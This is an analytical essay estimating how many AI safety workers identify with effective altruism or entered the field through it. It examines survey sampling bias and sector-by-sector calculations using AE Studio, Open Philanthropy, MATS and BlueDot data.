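Berg (2024), in *Survey for alignment researchers*, invited people on 3 February to fill in an anonymous form. AE Studio first estimated that it would take 5–10 minutes, then raised this to 10–15. One respondent took 30 minutes, including the optional written questions. For every eligible researcher who finished, AE Studio offered to give $40 to an AI safety organisation of the researcher's choice from a list. It stopped donating for new responses on 9 March, when the two surveys had raised about $10,000.

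Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024) that nearly all the researchers came to the survey through a post on LessWrong, the rationalist community's main website. Researchers needed a current grant for alignment work to be eligible, and effective altruists had to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause. Taken literally, the grant requirement would exclude salaried staff at AI companies, though some of them responded.

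The researchers' donations came to $3,720. At $40 each, that covers 93 people, three quarters of the 124 in the sample. The others may have had no grant, answered after the deadline or skipped the question about charities. AE Studio generally kept everyone in its analysis, whether or not they met the rule.

Naming an employer was optional. Respondents who named one worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research, METR, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and various much smaller groups. AE Studio's list has 25 entries, but AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, appears twice under different names. Google DeepMind is not on the list, although McAleese counted it among the largest employers of safety researchers.

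AE Studio asked the researchers about their background, their role and how much they had engaged with the alignment community. The researchers then filled in standard psychological questionnaires on their personality, their moral values, and their willingness to take risks and to wait for a larger reward. Finally, they rated their agreement with statements about the field, such as whether current research is on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives, and predicted how the community as a whole would respond to each statement.

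### Why the answers do not reveal affiliation

AE Studio does not report how many of the researchers identified with effective altruism. It asked them about their engagement with the alignment community. The write-up also describes statements about effective altruism, such as that it is a force for good, but AE Studio put those to the other sample. It published its code and the anonymised answers to both surveys in a repository called *alignment survey dashboard*, so anyone can check what else the forms contained.

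Comparing the two samples does not show the overlap either, because AE Studio wanted the second survey to cover effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment. Someone who ran an EA group and worked on interpretability therefore belonged in the researcher survey, and the published results would not show their connection to EA. When a reader asked about the overlap, AE Studio replied that some was unavoidable, but that the two groups gave very different answers about their involvement in alignment, which suggested that it had reached different people. That may be so, but different answers are expected when the surveys were meant to cover separate groups.

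The effective altruists AE Studio surveyed thought global health and animal welfare were more promising causes than AI risk, unlike the highly engaged respondents to the EA Survey. This surprised AE Studio, which attributed the difference to the wording of the questions and the kinds of people in each sample. The exclusion of technical alignment researchers may also help explain it, because it left out many of the effective altruists most likely to prioritise AI risk.

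Another approach is to infer affiliation from people's opinions. About 55% of the researchers and 80% of the effective altruists described themselves as politically progressive to some extent. Suppose that effective altruists in alignment are as progressive as the rest of the movement, and that 40% of the other alignment researchers are progressive. If p is the share of effective altruists among alignment researchers, then

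0.80p + 0.40(1 − p) = 0.55

which gives p = 37.5%. If 50% of the other researchers are progressive, p falls to 17%, and if only 20% are, it rises to 58%. Nobody has measured this figure, and effective altruists who choose technical work may have different politics from those who choose global health.

The questions on moral values have the same limitation. Both groups gave little weight to tradition, but the effective altruists valued compassion more and the researchers valued liberty more. These differences could arise even if every researcher were an effective altruist, because the movement's more libertarian members might be the ones who enter alignment. In the written answers, respondents described alignment researchers as more technical and practical than typical effective altruists or rationalists, though AE Studio's question invited that comparison.

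The survey gives a reason to be careful with insiders' guesses about the share of effective altruists in the field. Most of the researchers did not expect AGI within five years but thought most of their colleagues did. Only about a quarter of the effective altruists agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, yet they predicted that more than 40% would. The researchers were much better at predicting which research directions their colleagues favoured. People often discuss research directions at work, but many may not know which of their colleagues call themselves effective altruists.

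### Were the respondents unusually junior?

One LessWrong reader started the researcher survey but gave up because it was long and many of the compulsory questions seemed uninteresting. The reader speculated that busy, established researchers had done the same, especially as they might never have heard of AE Studio. That would leave a sample of more junior people, often not fully employed in alignment, and leaders of small, informal organisations. The reader thought this group was still worth surveying, but not what most people imagine when they read "alignment researchers".

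AE Studio pointed to its list of employers in reply. It also said about 80% of the sample had some funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. It thought a $40 donation for 15 minutes, or $160 an hour, was worth the time.

The reply answers only part of the objection. One respondent is enough to put OpenAI on the list, and "some funding" could mean a small grant for part-time work. About 22 of the 124 respondents (18%) said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. With so many leaders, the sample probably includes a good number of very small organisations, as the reader suspected.

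The respondents' limited experience is weaker evidence than it seems. Only about 40% had been involved for two years or more, but a fast-growing field always has many newcomers. If the number of researchers grew by 30% a year, as McAleese's unrounded totals suggest, and 15% of them left each year, then 57% would have joined within the past two years, close to the 60% in AE Studio's sample. The 15% is a guess, but newcomers would still make up a large share if fewer researchers left.

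Another respondent raised a problem with the donations. They had seen the survey in AI Safety Camp's chat workspace and filled it in mainly to earn $40 for the programme, which was short of money. They doubted that they had done enough to count as an alignment researcher. AI Safety Camp received 37 of the 93 donations, more than any other organisation. AE Studio replied that the programme had publicly appealed for funds, which could explain why so many respondents chose it, and that only 7 of the 124 respondents had said they were involved with it.

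The same respondent found in the data that some answers varied with experience. About 55% of researchers who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who had not. If EA identification differed as much between these groups, the share of EAs in the sample would depend heavily on how many junior researchers answered.

MATS reported in the comments that there were four men for every woman among its winter 2023–24 scholars and twelve for every woman among its mentors. AE Studio's sample had about nine men for every woman, which is closer to the mentors' ratio. This is slight evidence against the idea that most respondents were beginners, but LessWrong may attract more men than MATS does. MATS also reported that its applicants and mentors favoured much the same research as the survey respondents, with interpretability and evaluations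 ahead of theory.

McAleese's two counts imply that about 400 full-time equivalents worked on technical safety in early 2024. AE Studio therefore reached at most about a third of the field, and less if some of its respondents fell outside McAleese's definition.

### Surveys of leaders, forecasters and academics

In February 2026, the organisers of the invitation-only Summit on Existential Security surveyed attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers on existential risk and AI safety. The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and half thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive by 2033.

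One commenter objected that the group was "heavily selected for belief alignment" with a circle of people around effective altruism and two shared offices for safety researchers. The commenter argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, given them essays in favour of those ideas, and then presented the poll as the opinion of the field's leaders. The commenter guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. One of the organisers accepted that the criticism about selection was fair for an event about existential risk, but thought the essays had less influence than the commenter supposed, since many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading them.

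Another commenter named five groups with different views, including academic machine learning researchers, campaigners for a pause and people at Anthropic. An attendee thought that about half of these groups had a decent presence at the summit. According to a forum user whose wife attended, the event was run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations. Attendees' answers to a question about EA identification would therefore have reflected the guest list much more than the field.

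A 2022 forecasting tournament measured contact with the movement more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers four months of forecasts about catastrophic risks by 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. It reports that 42% of the experts had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts worked on several kinds of risk, not only AI, and had volunteered for a long project about human extinction. Attending a meetup also shows contact with the movement, not membership, so someone who had drifted away from a university EA group would still count.

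Surveys aimed at academics include fewer people from these circles, but they can have very few safety researchers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses (10%). About 9% of those who gave their occupation were safety researchers, and most of them came through a single fellowship in Cambridge, where Field also worked. This group's average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them answered those questions. They disagreed strongly that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. Because the group was so small and came mostly from one fellowship, that gap may have as much to do with the fellowship as with the profession.

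For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed a very different group of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, mainly people who had attended the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. About 71% worked in academia, and only 32 of the 93 worked mainly on technical research. Bo and colleagues asked what these researchers thought of studies with human participants, and did not collect detailed information on their political views. If they had asked about effective altruism, the share of effective altruists would probably have been lower than on LessWrong, partly because the sample included AI ethics researchers, some of whom criticise the movement's influence on AI safety.

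Interviews can explore someone's connection to the movement in more depth, but they usually include too few people to estimate a share. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) drew on interviews with 17 experts about the field's aims and strategy. If 7 of 17 randomly chosen researchers called themselves effective altruists, the share in the whole field could be from about 18% to 67%.

### Who sees the survey and who answers it

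Surveys that recruit through websites and events with ties to effective altruism overstate the movement's share of the field. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 people in a field are effective altruists, and 20% of them answer a survey, compared with 10% of the others. The sample then has 80 effective altruists and 60 others, so effective altruists make up 57% of the sample but only 40% of the field.

In general, if p is the true share and effective altruists are r times as likely to respond as everyone else, then

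share in the sample = pr ÷ (pr + 1 − p)

The factor r combines how likely people are to see the survey with how likely they are to answer once they have seen it. If effective altruists are twice as likely as others to read LessWrong that month and 1.5 times as likely to fill in the form once they see it, r is 3, and a true share of 40% becomes 67% in the sample.

More responses do not solve this problem. With 140 respondents, chance alone could move the result by about 8 percentage points in either direction. With 14,000 respondents from a much larger field, chance would hardly matter, but the result would still be 57% if r were 2.

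The organisation behind a survey can also affect r. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts, which runs large surveys of AI researchers, had received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of the movement. Some researchers suggested that this funding had influenced how it worded its questions about existential risk. People who distrust a sponsor because of such funding may refuse to take part, and they are unlikely to be effective altruists.

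### Who accepts the label

Reluctance to use the name has the opposite effect. A researcher might go to EA conferences every year, choose projects by the movement's principles and still answer "no" to avoid the association. Marta's "no", by contrast, would be accurate, because she no longer feels part of the movement.

People have several reasons to avoid the effective altruist label. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its founder had been one of the movement's best-known donors. AE Studio asked the effective altruists in its survey whether the crisis reflected deeper problems with the movement, and about as many agreed as disagreed. If people who volunteered for an EA survey had such doubts, some who are less attached to the movement probably avoid its name. Because of political attacks, an American official working on AI policy also has more to lose by telling a survey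 that they are an effective altruist in late 2026 than in 2021.

Modesty can have the same effect. The AI Safety Camp respondent wasn't sure they had done enough to count as an alignment researcher, and someone who gives little to charity may similarly doubt that they count as an effective altruist.

In the example, if a quarter of the 80 effective altruists who respond reject the label, 60 of the 140 respondents (43%) say "yes". That is close to the true 40%, but only because the two errors nearly cancel out. The table shows what the true share would be if a survey found 43% under other assumptions. Here, "effective altruist" means someone involved in the movement, whether or not they call themselves one.

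| How much more likely effective altruists are to respond | All accept the label | 75% accept it | 50% accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 43% | 57% | 86% |
| Twice as likely | 27% | 40% | 75% |
| Three times as likely | 20% | 31% | 67% |

The survey result could therefore mean that anywhere from a fifth to more than four fifths of the field is involved in the movement. The extremes are unlikely, but more moderate cases still range from 27% to 57%.

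Better methods could reduce both errors. Researchers could draw names at random from staff pages and author lists, then write repeatedly to people who had not answered. If late respondents were much less likely to be effective altruists than early ones, those who never replied would probably be less likely still. To deal with reluctance, researchers could ask separately whether people identify with the movement and what they have done, such as attending an EA event in the past year. Someone who dislikes the label may still answer the second question honestly, though researchers would have to decide whether attending one event makes someone an effective altruist.

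## How many entered through effective altruism: funders' and training programmes' surveys

People can come to AI safety through a university EA group without considering themselves effective altruists, so to count them, researchers have to ask how they got into the work. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, ran the most detailed surveys of this kind in 2020 and 2023 to learn which recruitment efforts deserved its grants. Training programmes such as MATS also follow up with their participants, mostly to find out what work they do afterwards.

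### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

In autumn 2020 Open Philanthropy sent a questionnaire to 242 people, and 217 (90%) completed it. Open Philanthropy offered each person $200 for an estimated two hours' work, though most people probably took closer to three.

Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in technical AI safety, biosecurity, community-building and other fields to recommend people. It wanted people who were doing or interested in "longtermist priority work", whose careers looked unusually valuable, and who had mostly come to the advisers' attention since mid-2017. Invitees also had to know EA ideas well enough, or be close enough to someone in the community, that detailed questions about the movement would not seem strange. Open Philanthropy says a few respondents did not meet every criterion.

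Rose (2021) sorted respondents to the *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* by the work they seemed likely to aim for in the medium term. Three categories concerned AI: technical work, policy, and everything else, including forecasting and other jobs at AI companies. These categories do not show how many respondents were already working on AI. Many respondents were young, and a large group was undecided. About 15% had a clear interest in two or more areas, so Rose had to choose one for them. The results on what had influenced people cover all respondents, including those in biosecurity and community-building.

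Rose read each respondent's account of how they first encountered "EA/EA-adjacent ideas", which included longtermism, work on global catastrophic risks and parts of rationalism as well as effective altruism itself. Another person played some part in 79 of the 217 cases (36%) and a central part in roughly a quarter. No one person appeared as the introducer more than twice. The median age at first encounter was 20, and the median year was 2015.

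The broad definition makes it harder to say who entered through EA. A student who decided to work on AI after reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had met an EA-adjacent idea, even if they had never heard of effective altruism. Thirteen respondents described finding two parts of this network separately, and some of them, for example, came across LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell and only later learned they were connected.

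### How the survey divided the credit

Open Philanthropy measured influence in several ways, and the answers depended on how it asked. It first used an open question, asking respondents to think of anything since their teenage years that had increased the good they expected to do, then choose the four most important factors. Later it showed them a list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places, nearly all connected with EA or rationalism, and asked them to rate how much each had helped or hindered them.

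Rose converted these ratings into "impact points". An influence got 1 point if it had helped slightly, 3 if it had helped, and 10 if it had helped a lot. Respondents could give the highest rating at most three times. Hindrances got −1, −3 or −10 points. If someone gave two ratings to one influence, Rose averaged them.

Suppose Marta had taken the survey and her four main factors were her university's EA group, a coaching call with 80,000 Hours, her doctoral supervisor and her mother. Rose usually split the credit for a coaching call equally between 80,000 Hours and the adviser.

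| Influence on Marta | Share of her top factors | Her rating from the list | Impact points | Share of her impact points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University EA group | 25% | Helped a lot | 10 | 67% |
| 80,000 Hours | 12.5% | Helped | 3 | 20% |
| Her adviser there | 12.5% | Not on the list | | |
| Doctoral supervisor | 25% | Not on the list | | |
| Mother | 25% | Not on the list | | |
| LessWrong | 0% | Slightly hindered, and also helped | 1 | 7% |
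| Open Philanthropy | 0% | Slightly helped | 1 | 7% |

The EA group gets a quarter of the credit on the first measure and two thirds on the second, which leaves out her mother and her supervisor because they were not on the list. Impact points can therefore be used to compare one EA group with another, but they don't measure how important EA was compared with family, school or an interest in computers.

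Rose also weighted the results by advisers' guesses of the altruistic value of each respondent's future career. OpenAI did far better in the weighted results, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. The unweighted results are the better guide for counting people.

Giving respondents a list affected their answers. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents chose from the list, but 13th or 15th when they answered freely. Respondents also knew that the foundation could see who gave each answer. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about 20% chose an organisation, writing or meeting place from the list over one they had earlier named among the most important things in their lives.

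The open question is therefore better evidence about entry. It produced 867 answers, about four per person, and Rose judged that 45–50% of them clearly concerned EA or neighbouring ideas. The rest were things like a supportive family or a naturally open mind. The share of people who gave at least one EA-related answer could be quite different. It would be about 43% (93 of the 217 respondents) if those answers came from as few people as possible, and more than 90% if they were spread at random.

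Among the answers that named a specific person, organisation, piece of writing or group, organisations received about 40% of the credit, individuals 30%, writings 15%, and groups and discussion sites 10%. Influences that did well on most measures included 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and the writings of Bostrom, Peter Singer and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist community. University groups received 65–75% of the credit that went to EA groups of any kind, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40–55%.

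### What a hand-picked sample can show

Because 90% of invitees replied, non-response could not have changed the result much. Whether all or none of the 25 people who did not reply had met EA ideas through another person, the share among the 242 invitees would be between 33% and 43%. But a high response rate does not correct for bias in how the foundation chose whom to invite. Marta would probably not have been on the list, because she had left the movement and no adviser would have thought of her. A machine learning professor who had become interested in safety through an academic colleague was even less likely to be on it.

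The respondents were much more engaged with effective altruism than those in that year's EA Survey. They were also more likely to have studied at a leading university. 44% had taken their first degree at one of 15 such universities, compared with about 15% in the 2019 EA Survey. Familiarity with EA was almost a requirement for being included, so a high share of respondents influenced by EA is very weak evidence about the whole field.

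Rose also warns that the data are mainly about "success stories" and mostly leave out people who started towards this work and gave up, or whom the movement put off completely. If an EA group recruited five students to AI safety and persuaded ten others that the subject was silly, the survey could record only the five. Most of the influences it recorded probably date from 2015 to 2018, so it is better evidence about that period than about 2020.

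The survey shows that a good number of people took these routes. Without being given a list to choose from, at least 90 or so respondents named something connected with EA or neighbouring communities among the most important influences on their work. Not all of them worked on AI, but the field had perhaps a few hundred people in 2020, so even half of them would have been a substantial part of it.

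### The survey of 2023

The foundation repeated the survey in 2023 with 329 respondents. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, reports that 60% of them named a programme or organisation funded by the foundation's recruitment and training team among their top four influences. Respondents named university groups most often (82 people, 25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (66, 20%) and the movement's EA Global and EAGx conferences (38, 12%). Thirty-seven people named Yudkowsky's writing.

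80,000 Hours uses the 60% as evidence that deliberate recruitment helped AI safety grow. The figure doesn't measure how many people entered through EA, because it includes some programmes that taught AI safety directly and leaves out people who credited only the books of Singer, MacAskill or Ord. The largest category, university groups, is also ambiguous, since some groups are about effective altruism and others about AI safety. The respondents worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks in general, and some came to the survey through organisations that the foundation funds to recruit people. Bergal warns that the sample may be unrepresentative and that respondents may have thought first of the foundation's grantees because they knew who was asking.

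The results mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, when few people owed their careers to dedicated AI safety training. Redwood Research, MATS and the online AI safety course later run by BlueDot Impact together account for at most 20 of the 329 respondents (6%). Such courses have since grown a lot.

Bergal also collected nine accounts from people doing AI safety work, most of them recent entrants, and says the selection is partly cherry-picked. Five of the nine people say effective altruism was part of their route. Catherine Brewer, for instance, found 80,000 Hours while searching for career advice, joined Oxford's EA group and argued about AI with friends there. The other four describe more direct routes to AI. Adam Kaufman, for example, joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety students, met the head of Redwood at one of the students' retreats and went to work at Redwood after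 MATS.

### What MATS and BlueDot know about their participants

Neither MATS nor BlueDot has published the share of its participants who identify with effective altruism or entered the field through it. MATS has analysed its applicants by education, enrolment, gender and race, and knows a lot about what they do next.

MATS has also asked mentors to rate participants' commitment to reducing AI risk. For the winter of 2023–24, the median rating was 8 out of 10, and 85% of participants were rated 6 or above. A score of 5 meant the participant was partly motivated by reducing AI risk but might switch if the work became too inconvenient. The ratings do not measure affiliation with effective altruism, since someone who had never heard of it could score 10. In the same discussion, MATS acknowledged its "obvious associations" with longtermists and rationalists in Berkeley, and said these might discourage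 some AI governance researchers from becoming mentors.

The table shows what the programmes report about later work.

| Programme and cohort | People | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2021–22 to summer 2023 | 72 of about 157 alumni | 78% in alignment work in 2024, including 29% doing it independently |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | 36 | 61% working full time on AI safety within five months |
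| MATS, all cohorts up to 2025 | 123 respondents | At least half at AI safety organisations |
| BlueDot, 2022 alignment course | 342 | 36% working roughly full time on AI safety by early 2024, up from 5% at the start |
| BlueDot, all courses since 2021 | More than 7,000 | About 14% in full-time AI safety roles by 2026 |

The 78% in the first row is based on the 56 alumni who replied to the survey. The true share doing alignment work would be 36% if none of the alumni who didn't reply were doing it, and 90% if all of them were.

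The 2025 results need more caution. MATS describes its respondents as skewed towards engaged and successful alumni and treats the findings as an upper bound. In its summary, MATS says that 50–80% or more work at AI safety organisations, but its table gives 83–100% for every cohort. The table also lists all 18 respondents from the latest cohort as working at leading AI companies and 94% of them as working at AI safety organisations. Both figures can be right only if nearly all 18 were counted in both categories.

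BlueDot's total is more useful for judging the size of the field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says that nearly 1,000 of the people BlueDot has reached now have full-time AI safety roles. That would be about 90% of the field by McAleese's 2025 count of 1,100 full-time equivalents. This is hardly believable, because BlueDot began in 2021 and many researchers had joined before then or never took an introductory course. Either BlueDot counts jobs that McAleese would leave out, or the field is considerably larger than his count. Independent researchers are one likely difference. McAleese's 2025 list includes almost nobody who works alone, but independent researchers made up a third of the 2024 MATS extension group, and only 6% worked at technical safety organisations.

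### Signs of change by 2025 and 2026

Bergal thinks that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that people now more often encounter the subject directly. Bergal helps fund much of the field's recruitment and so sees many careers begin, but gives no percentages. Olvera, writing from inside effective altruism, had the same impression.

The earlier pattern may be partly because few people outside effective altruism were talking about the problem. Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher, interviewed close to 100 AI researchers about safety, and only 39% had heard of AI alignment, according to a summary from the AI Safety Field-Building Hub. A student in an ordinary computer science department could therefore easily finish a degree without encountering the subject, while an EA group might discuss it every week.

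The number of people trying to enter AI safety has since grown far faster than the effective altruism movement seems to have. MATS had 461 applicants for its summer 2023 programme and took 60 people into the main research phase. For summer 2026, it had 2,210 applicants, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, and made about 120 offers. Kairos and Constellation, which support AI safety training, expect all research fellowships combined to train about 2,000 people in 2026.

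BlueDot's figures allow a rough check on how many of these newcomers could be committed effective altruists. The high estimate for the highly engaged community in 2024 was 4,400 people. Even if all of them had taken a BlueDot course, at least 2,600 of its 7,000 students (37%) would have come from elsewhere. If half had taken one, 69% of students would have come from elsewhere. Turnover in the movement could change these figures, and committed effective altruists may be more likely than other students to go on to safety jobs. But most students on these introductory courses must have come from outside the movement's core, unless nearly all of that core enrolled.

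The share of MATS applicants with doctorates or in doctoral programmes rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2025–26, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%. That fits a field attracting more established researchers, though effective altruists take doctorates too. The doctoral share then appears to fall to 8% in summer 2026. However, the categories for that round add up to only 75% of applicants, compared with roughly 100% before, so a change in the application form could explain much of the drop.

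Personal contacts still matter, but contacts within AI safety may now help applicants in the way EA contacts used to. MATS (2026) found that a reference from an AI safety organisation was more strongly associated with selection than any other type of reference. An applicant could earn such a reference through an internship without going to an EA event.

Whether these newer routes count as entry through EA depends partly on how one treats their funding. Coefficient Giving, a foundation inspired by EA, funds MATS, BlueDot and many university groups, and its recruitment and training team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. A physics student who takes BlueDot's course because of an advertisement and then joins MATS may meet few EA ideas, even though the foundation's money paid for both programmes. Funding alone does not amount to entry through EA, but counting every programme funded by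 an EA-inspired donor would give a much higher share of people who entered that way.

### Who would have entered anyway

People who entered AI safety through effective altruism seem to differ in how much they needed it. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that he had been fairly sure he would go into finance before a call with 80,000 Hours, and that he later nearly accepted a full-time job at a trading firm. Without EA, he might well have had another career, by his own account. Brewer, who also entered through EA, thought that her friends in Oxford had perhaps made her take AI safety seriously six months sooner. Julian Hazell, who now makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, credits one of its career grants and a fellowship with speeding up his career, and says he would probably have entered the field anyway.

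MATS asked its summer 2023 participants what they would have done without the programme, and allowed more than one answer. Half said independent research, 46% said learning skills on their own, and 41% said working at a technology company. If the research and study would have been about AI safety, between 50% and 96% of participants would have spent the summer on AI safety anyway, depending on how many gave both of those answers. One said they would have written a pure mathematics thesis, and another said they would have helped make AI more capable.

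Later answers from MATS alumni suggest that the programme mattered even to people who would have stayed in the field. In the 2024 survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. That figure includes people who answered only "possibly", and respondents had to guess what would have happened otherwise. Gratitude for the salary, mentor and friends they gained through MATS may also have influenced their answers. All these answers concern only MATS, so they do not show whether participants would have reached it without an EA group or an 80,000 Hours adviser.

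80,000 Hours illustrates BlueDot's effect with an assumed figure rather than a measured one. It supposes that the courses made each of the nearly 1,000 alumni now in the field about 10% more likely to join, and concludes that BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. If 1,000 people entered and the courses raised everyone's chances by 10%, about 909 (1,000 ÷ 1.1) would have entered without them, a difference of 91. A 50% increase would mean 333 extra careers, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumed effect.

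Some of the 1,000 probably worked in the field before they enrolled, so the course should not be credited with bringing them in. On the 2022 course, 18 of 342 students already worked on AI safety. If the same proportion held for all 7,000 people, about 370 already did when they started, leaving roughly 630 others. A 10% increase in the chance of entry would then account for 57 careers. The 2022 students may have been unusual, however.

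The effect on the whole field can be smaller still, because jobs and places on courses are limited. MATS made about 120 offers to 2,210 applicants in 2026. If an EA group had not persuaded one of the successful applicants to apply, someone else would probably have taken the place. The group would have changed who entered, and perhaps how good they were, but it would have added a person to the field only if the successful applicant went on to a job that nobody else could have filled, or started an organisation that created new jobs. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research after taking part in MATS, says that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist" without the programme. Apollo had 19 full-time equivalents by 2025, according to McAleese's list.

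## Combining the evidence into an estimate of the effective altruist share

No survey has asked a representative sample of AI safety workers whether they are effective altruists or how they came to the work. Counts of the field don't record affiliation, so anyone estimating the share has to combine them with surveys about affiliation that reach only part of the field.

| Source and population | Method | Year | Connection to EA measured | Likely direction of error |
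|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilton: people working directly on existential risk from AI | Three estimates combined | 2022 | None | Size too low for any broader definition of safety |
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*: staff at listed organisations | Organisation count | 2025 | None | Size too low, mainly because academics are missing |
| Silva and Oduro: safety papers at ten conferences | Language model sorted the abstracts | 2020–2025 | None | Size too high if every author counts as a full-time worker |
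| Todd: highly engaged effective altruists working on AI | EA Survey answers scaled up | 2019 | Identification | Number too high, because it includes students and part-time workers |
| *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*: 124 alignment researchers | Online survey, mostly through LessWrong | 2024 | None published | Any EA share from this sample would be too high |
| Forecasting Research Institute: experts on catastrophic risks in a forecasting tournament | Question about EA meetups | 2022 | Contact (42% had been to one) | Too high, because the experts volunteered for a project on extinction |
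| Open Philanthropy: 217 people recommended by advisers | Open question about influences | 2020 | Influence (45–50% of answers concerned EA or neighbouring ideas) | Too high, because familiarity with EA was nearly a requirement |
| *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*: 329 people working on catastrophic risks or likely to | Open question about influences | 2023 | Influence (60% named a programme the foundation funded) | Probably too high, because some respondents came through those programmes |

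In these sources, counts of people working on AI safety tend to be too low and counts of effective altruists too high. Both errors inflate the estimated share, which is why the figures quoted in 2022 implied a share above 100%.

### Adding up the sectors

A safer method is to split the field into sectors, multiply the size of each sector by the share of its workers who are effective altruists, add up the results, and divide by the size of the whole field. If the sector sizes are s and the shares are p, then

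share = (s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + s₃p₃ + s₄p₄) ÷ (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)

Nobody has measured p for any sector. The nearest thing to evidence is a comment by Ben West on Koehler's essay *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025). West thought that trust and safety teams at the leading AI companies were usually less than 25% effective altruists, while the "scrappiest" safety projects West had worked on were more than 80%. These are one person's impressions of two unusual kinds of workplace. Trust and safety teams deal largely with the misuse of products, and West's projects are unlikely to be typical of nonprofits.

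The next table uses the largest available estimate for each sector. Every EA share in it is an assumption.

| Sector | Size (FTE) | Basis of the size | Share who identify with EA (assumed) | Effective altruists (FTE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies | 373 | Olson's tally, known second-hand | 10–30% | 37–112 |
| Government bodies | 140 | McAleese's guesses | 10–30% | 14–42 |
| Universities | 1,200 | Number of papers measured; authors and hours assumed | 3–15% | 36–180 |
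| Nonprofits, training programmes and smaller companies | 660 | McAleese's guesses | 30–65% | 198–429 |
| Whole field | 2,373 | | 12–32% (calculated) | 285–763 |

The range for companies extends slightly above West's 25% because alignment teams probably have more effective altruists than trust and safety teams do. The top of the nonprofit range is well below 80% because the sector includes groups that did not grow out of the movement, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. The university range is low because the number of authors has risen too fast for EA recruitment to explain much of the increase. There is no evidence for the government range.

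The EA Survey gives an estimate of about 460 people in 2024, with a range of 235 to 900, and the sector method gives a range of 285 to 763. The two calculations use different data, so their overlap is mildly reassuring, but it is only a partial check because ranges this wide were likely to overlap.

For EA entry, the sector sizes stay the same and the shares change.

| Sector | Size (FTE) | Share who entered through EA (assumed) | Entrants (FTE) |
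|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies | 373 | 15–45% | 56–168 |
| Government bodies | 140 | 15–40% | 21–56 |
| Universities | 1,200 | 5–20% | 60–240 |
| Nonprofits, training programmes and smaller companies | 660 | 45–80% | 297–528 |
| Whole field | 2,373 | 18–42% (calculated) | 434–992 |

These shares are higher because we also assume, as seems likely, that people like Marta, who came through a university EA group and later drifted away, outnumber those who joined the movement after starting safety work.

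Both calculations measure shares of working time, because they count workers in full-time equivalents. The low end of each range adds together all the low values and the high end all the high ones, so the true figure is more likely to be near the middle, which is 22% for identification and 30% for entry.

Almost half the width of the identification range comes from the nonprofit sector, where the assumed share runs from 30% to 65%. This is also the easiest part to improve, since most nonprofits list their staff online. If 100 people drawn at random from those lists answered whether they identify as effective altruists, their answers would give the sector's share to within about 10 percentage points. The sector would then contribute only about 3 points of error to the figure for the whole field.

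### How coverage changes the answer

Suppose that 60% of the 1,100 workers on McAleese's list are effective altruists, and that so are 15% of another 1,900 people who work on AI safety but aren't on the list. Both percentages are invented for illustration. There are then 660 effective altruists on the list and 285 off it, so their share of all 3,000 workers is 945 ÷ 3,000, or 31.5%. A survey that got honest answers from everyone on the list would give 60%, nearly twice the true figure.

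In this example, the share among unlisted workers affects the result more than the share among listed ones. A 10-point error in the 15% figure for unlisted workers changes the result by 6.3 points, compared with 3.7 points for the same error in the 60% figure for listed workers. Yet nearly all the available evidence concerns people close to the listed organisations.

The sector calculation behaves in the same way. The table keeps the assumed EA shares and changes only who belongs to the field.

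| Who counts | Size of the field | Identification | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's listed organisations only | 1,095 | 21–49% | 31–61% |
| Wider company count, with academics at 300 FTE | 1,473 | 18–43% | 26–55% |
| Wider company count, with academics at 1,200 FTE | 2,373 | 12–32% | 18–42% |
| Wider company count, with 3,000 academics counted as people | 4,173 | 8–25% | 13–32% |

The estimate in the top row is probably too low because the calculation uses the same EA share for academics whose groups are on McAleese's list, such as those at CHAI, as for safety paper authors in general. The academics on the list are likely to have closer ties to EA.

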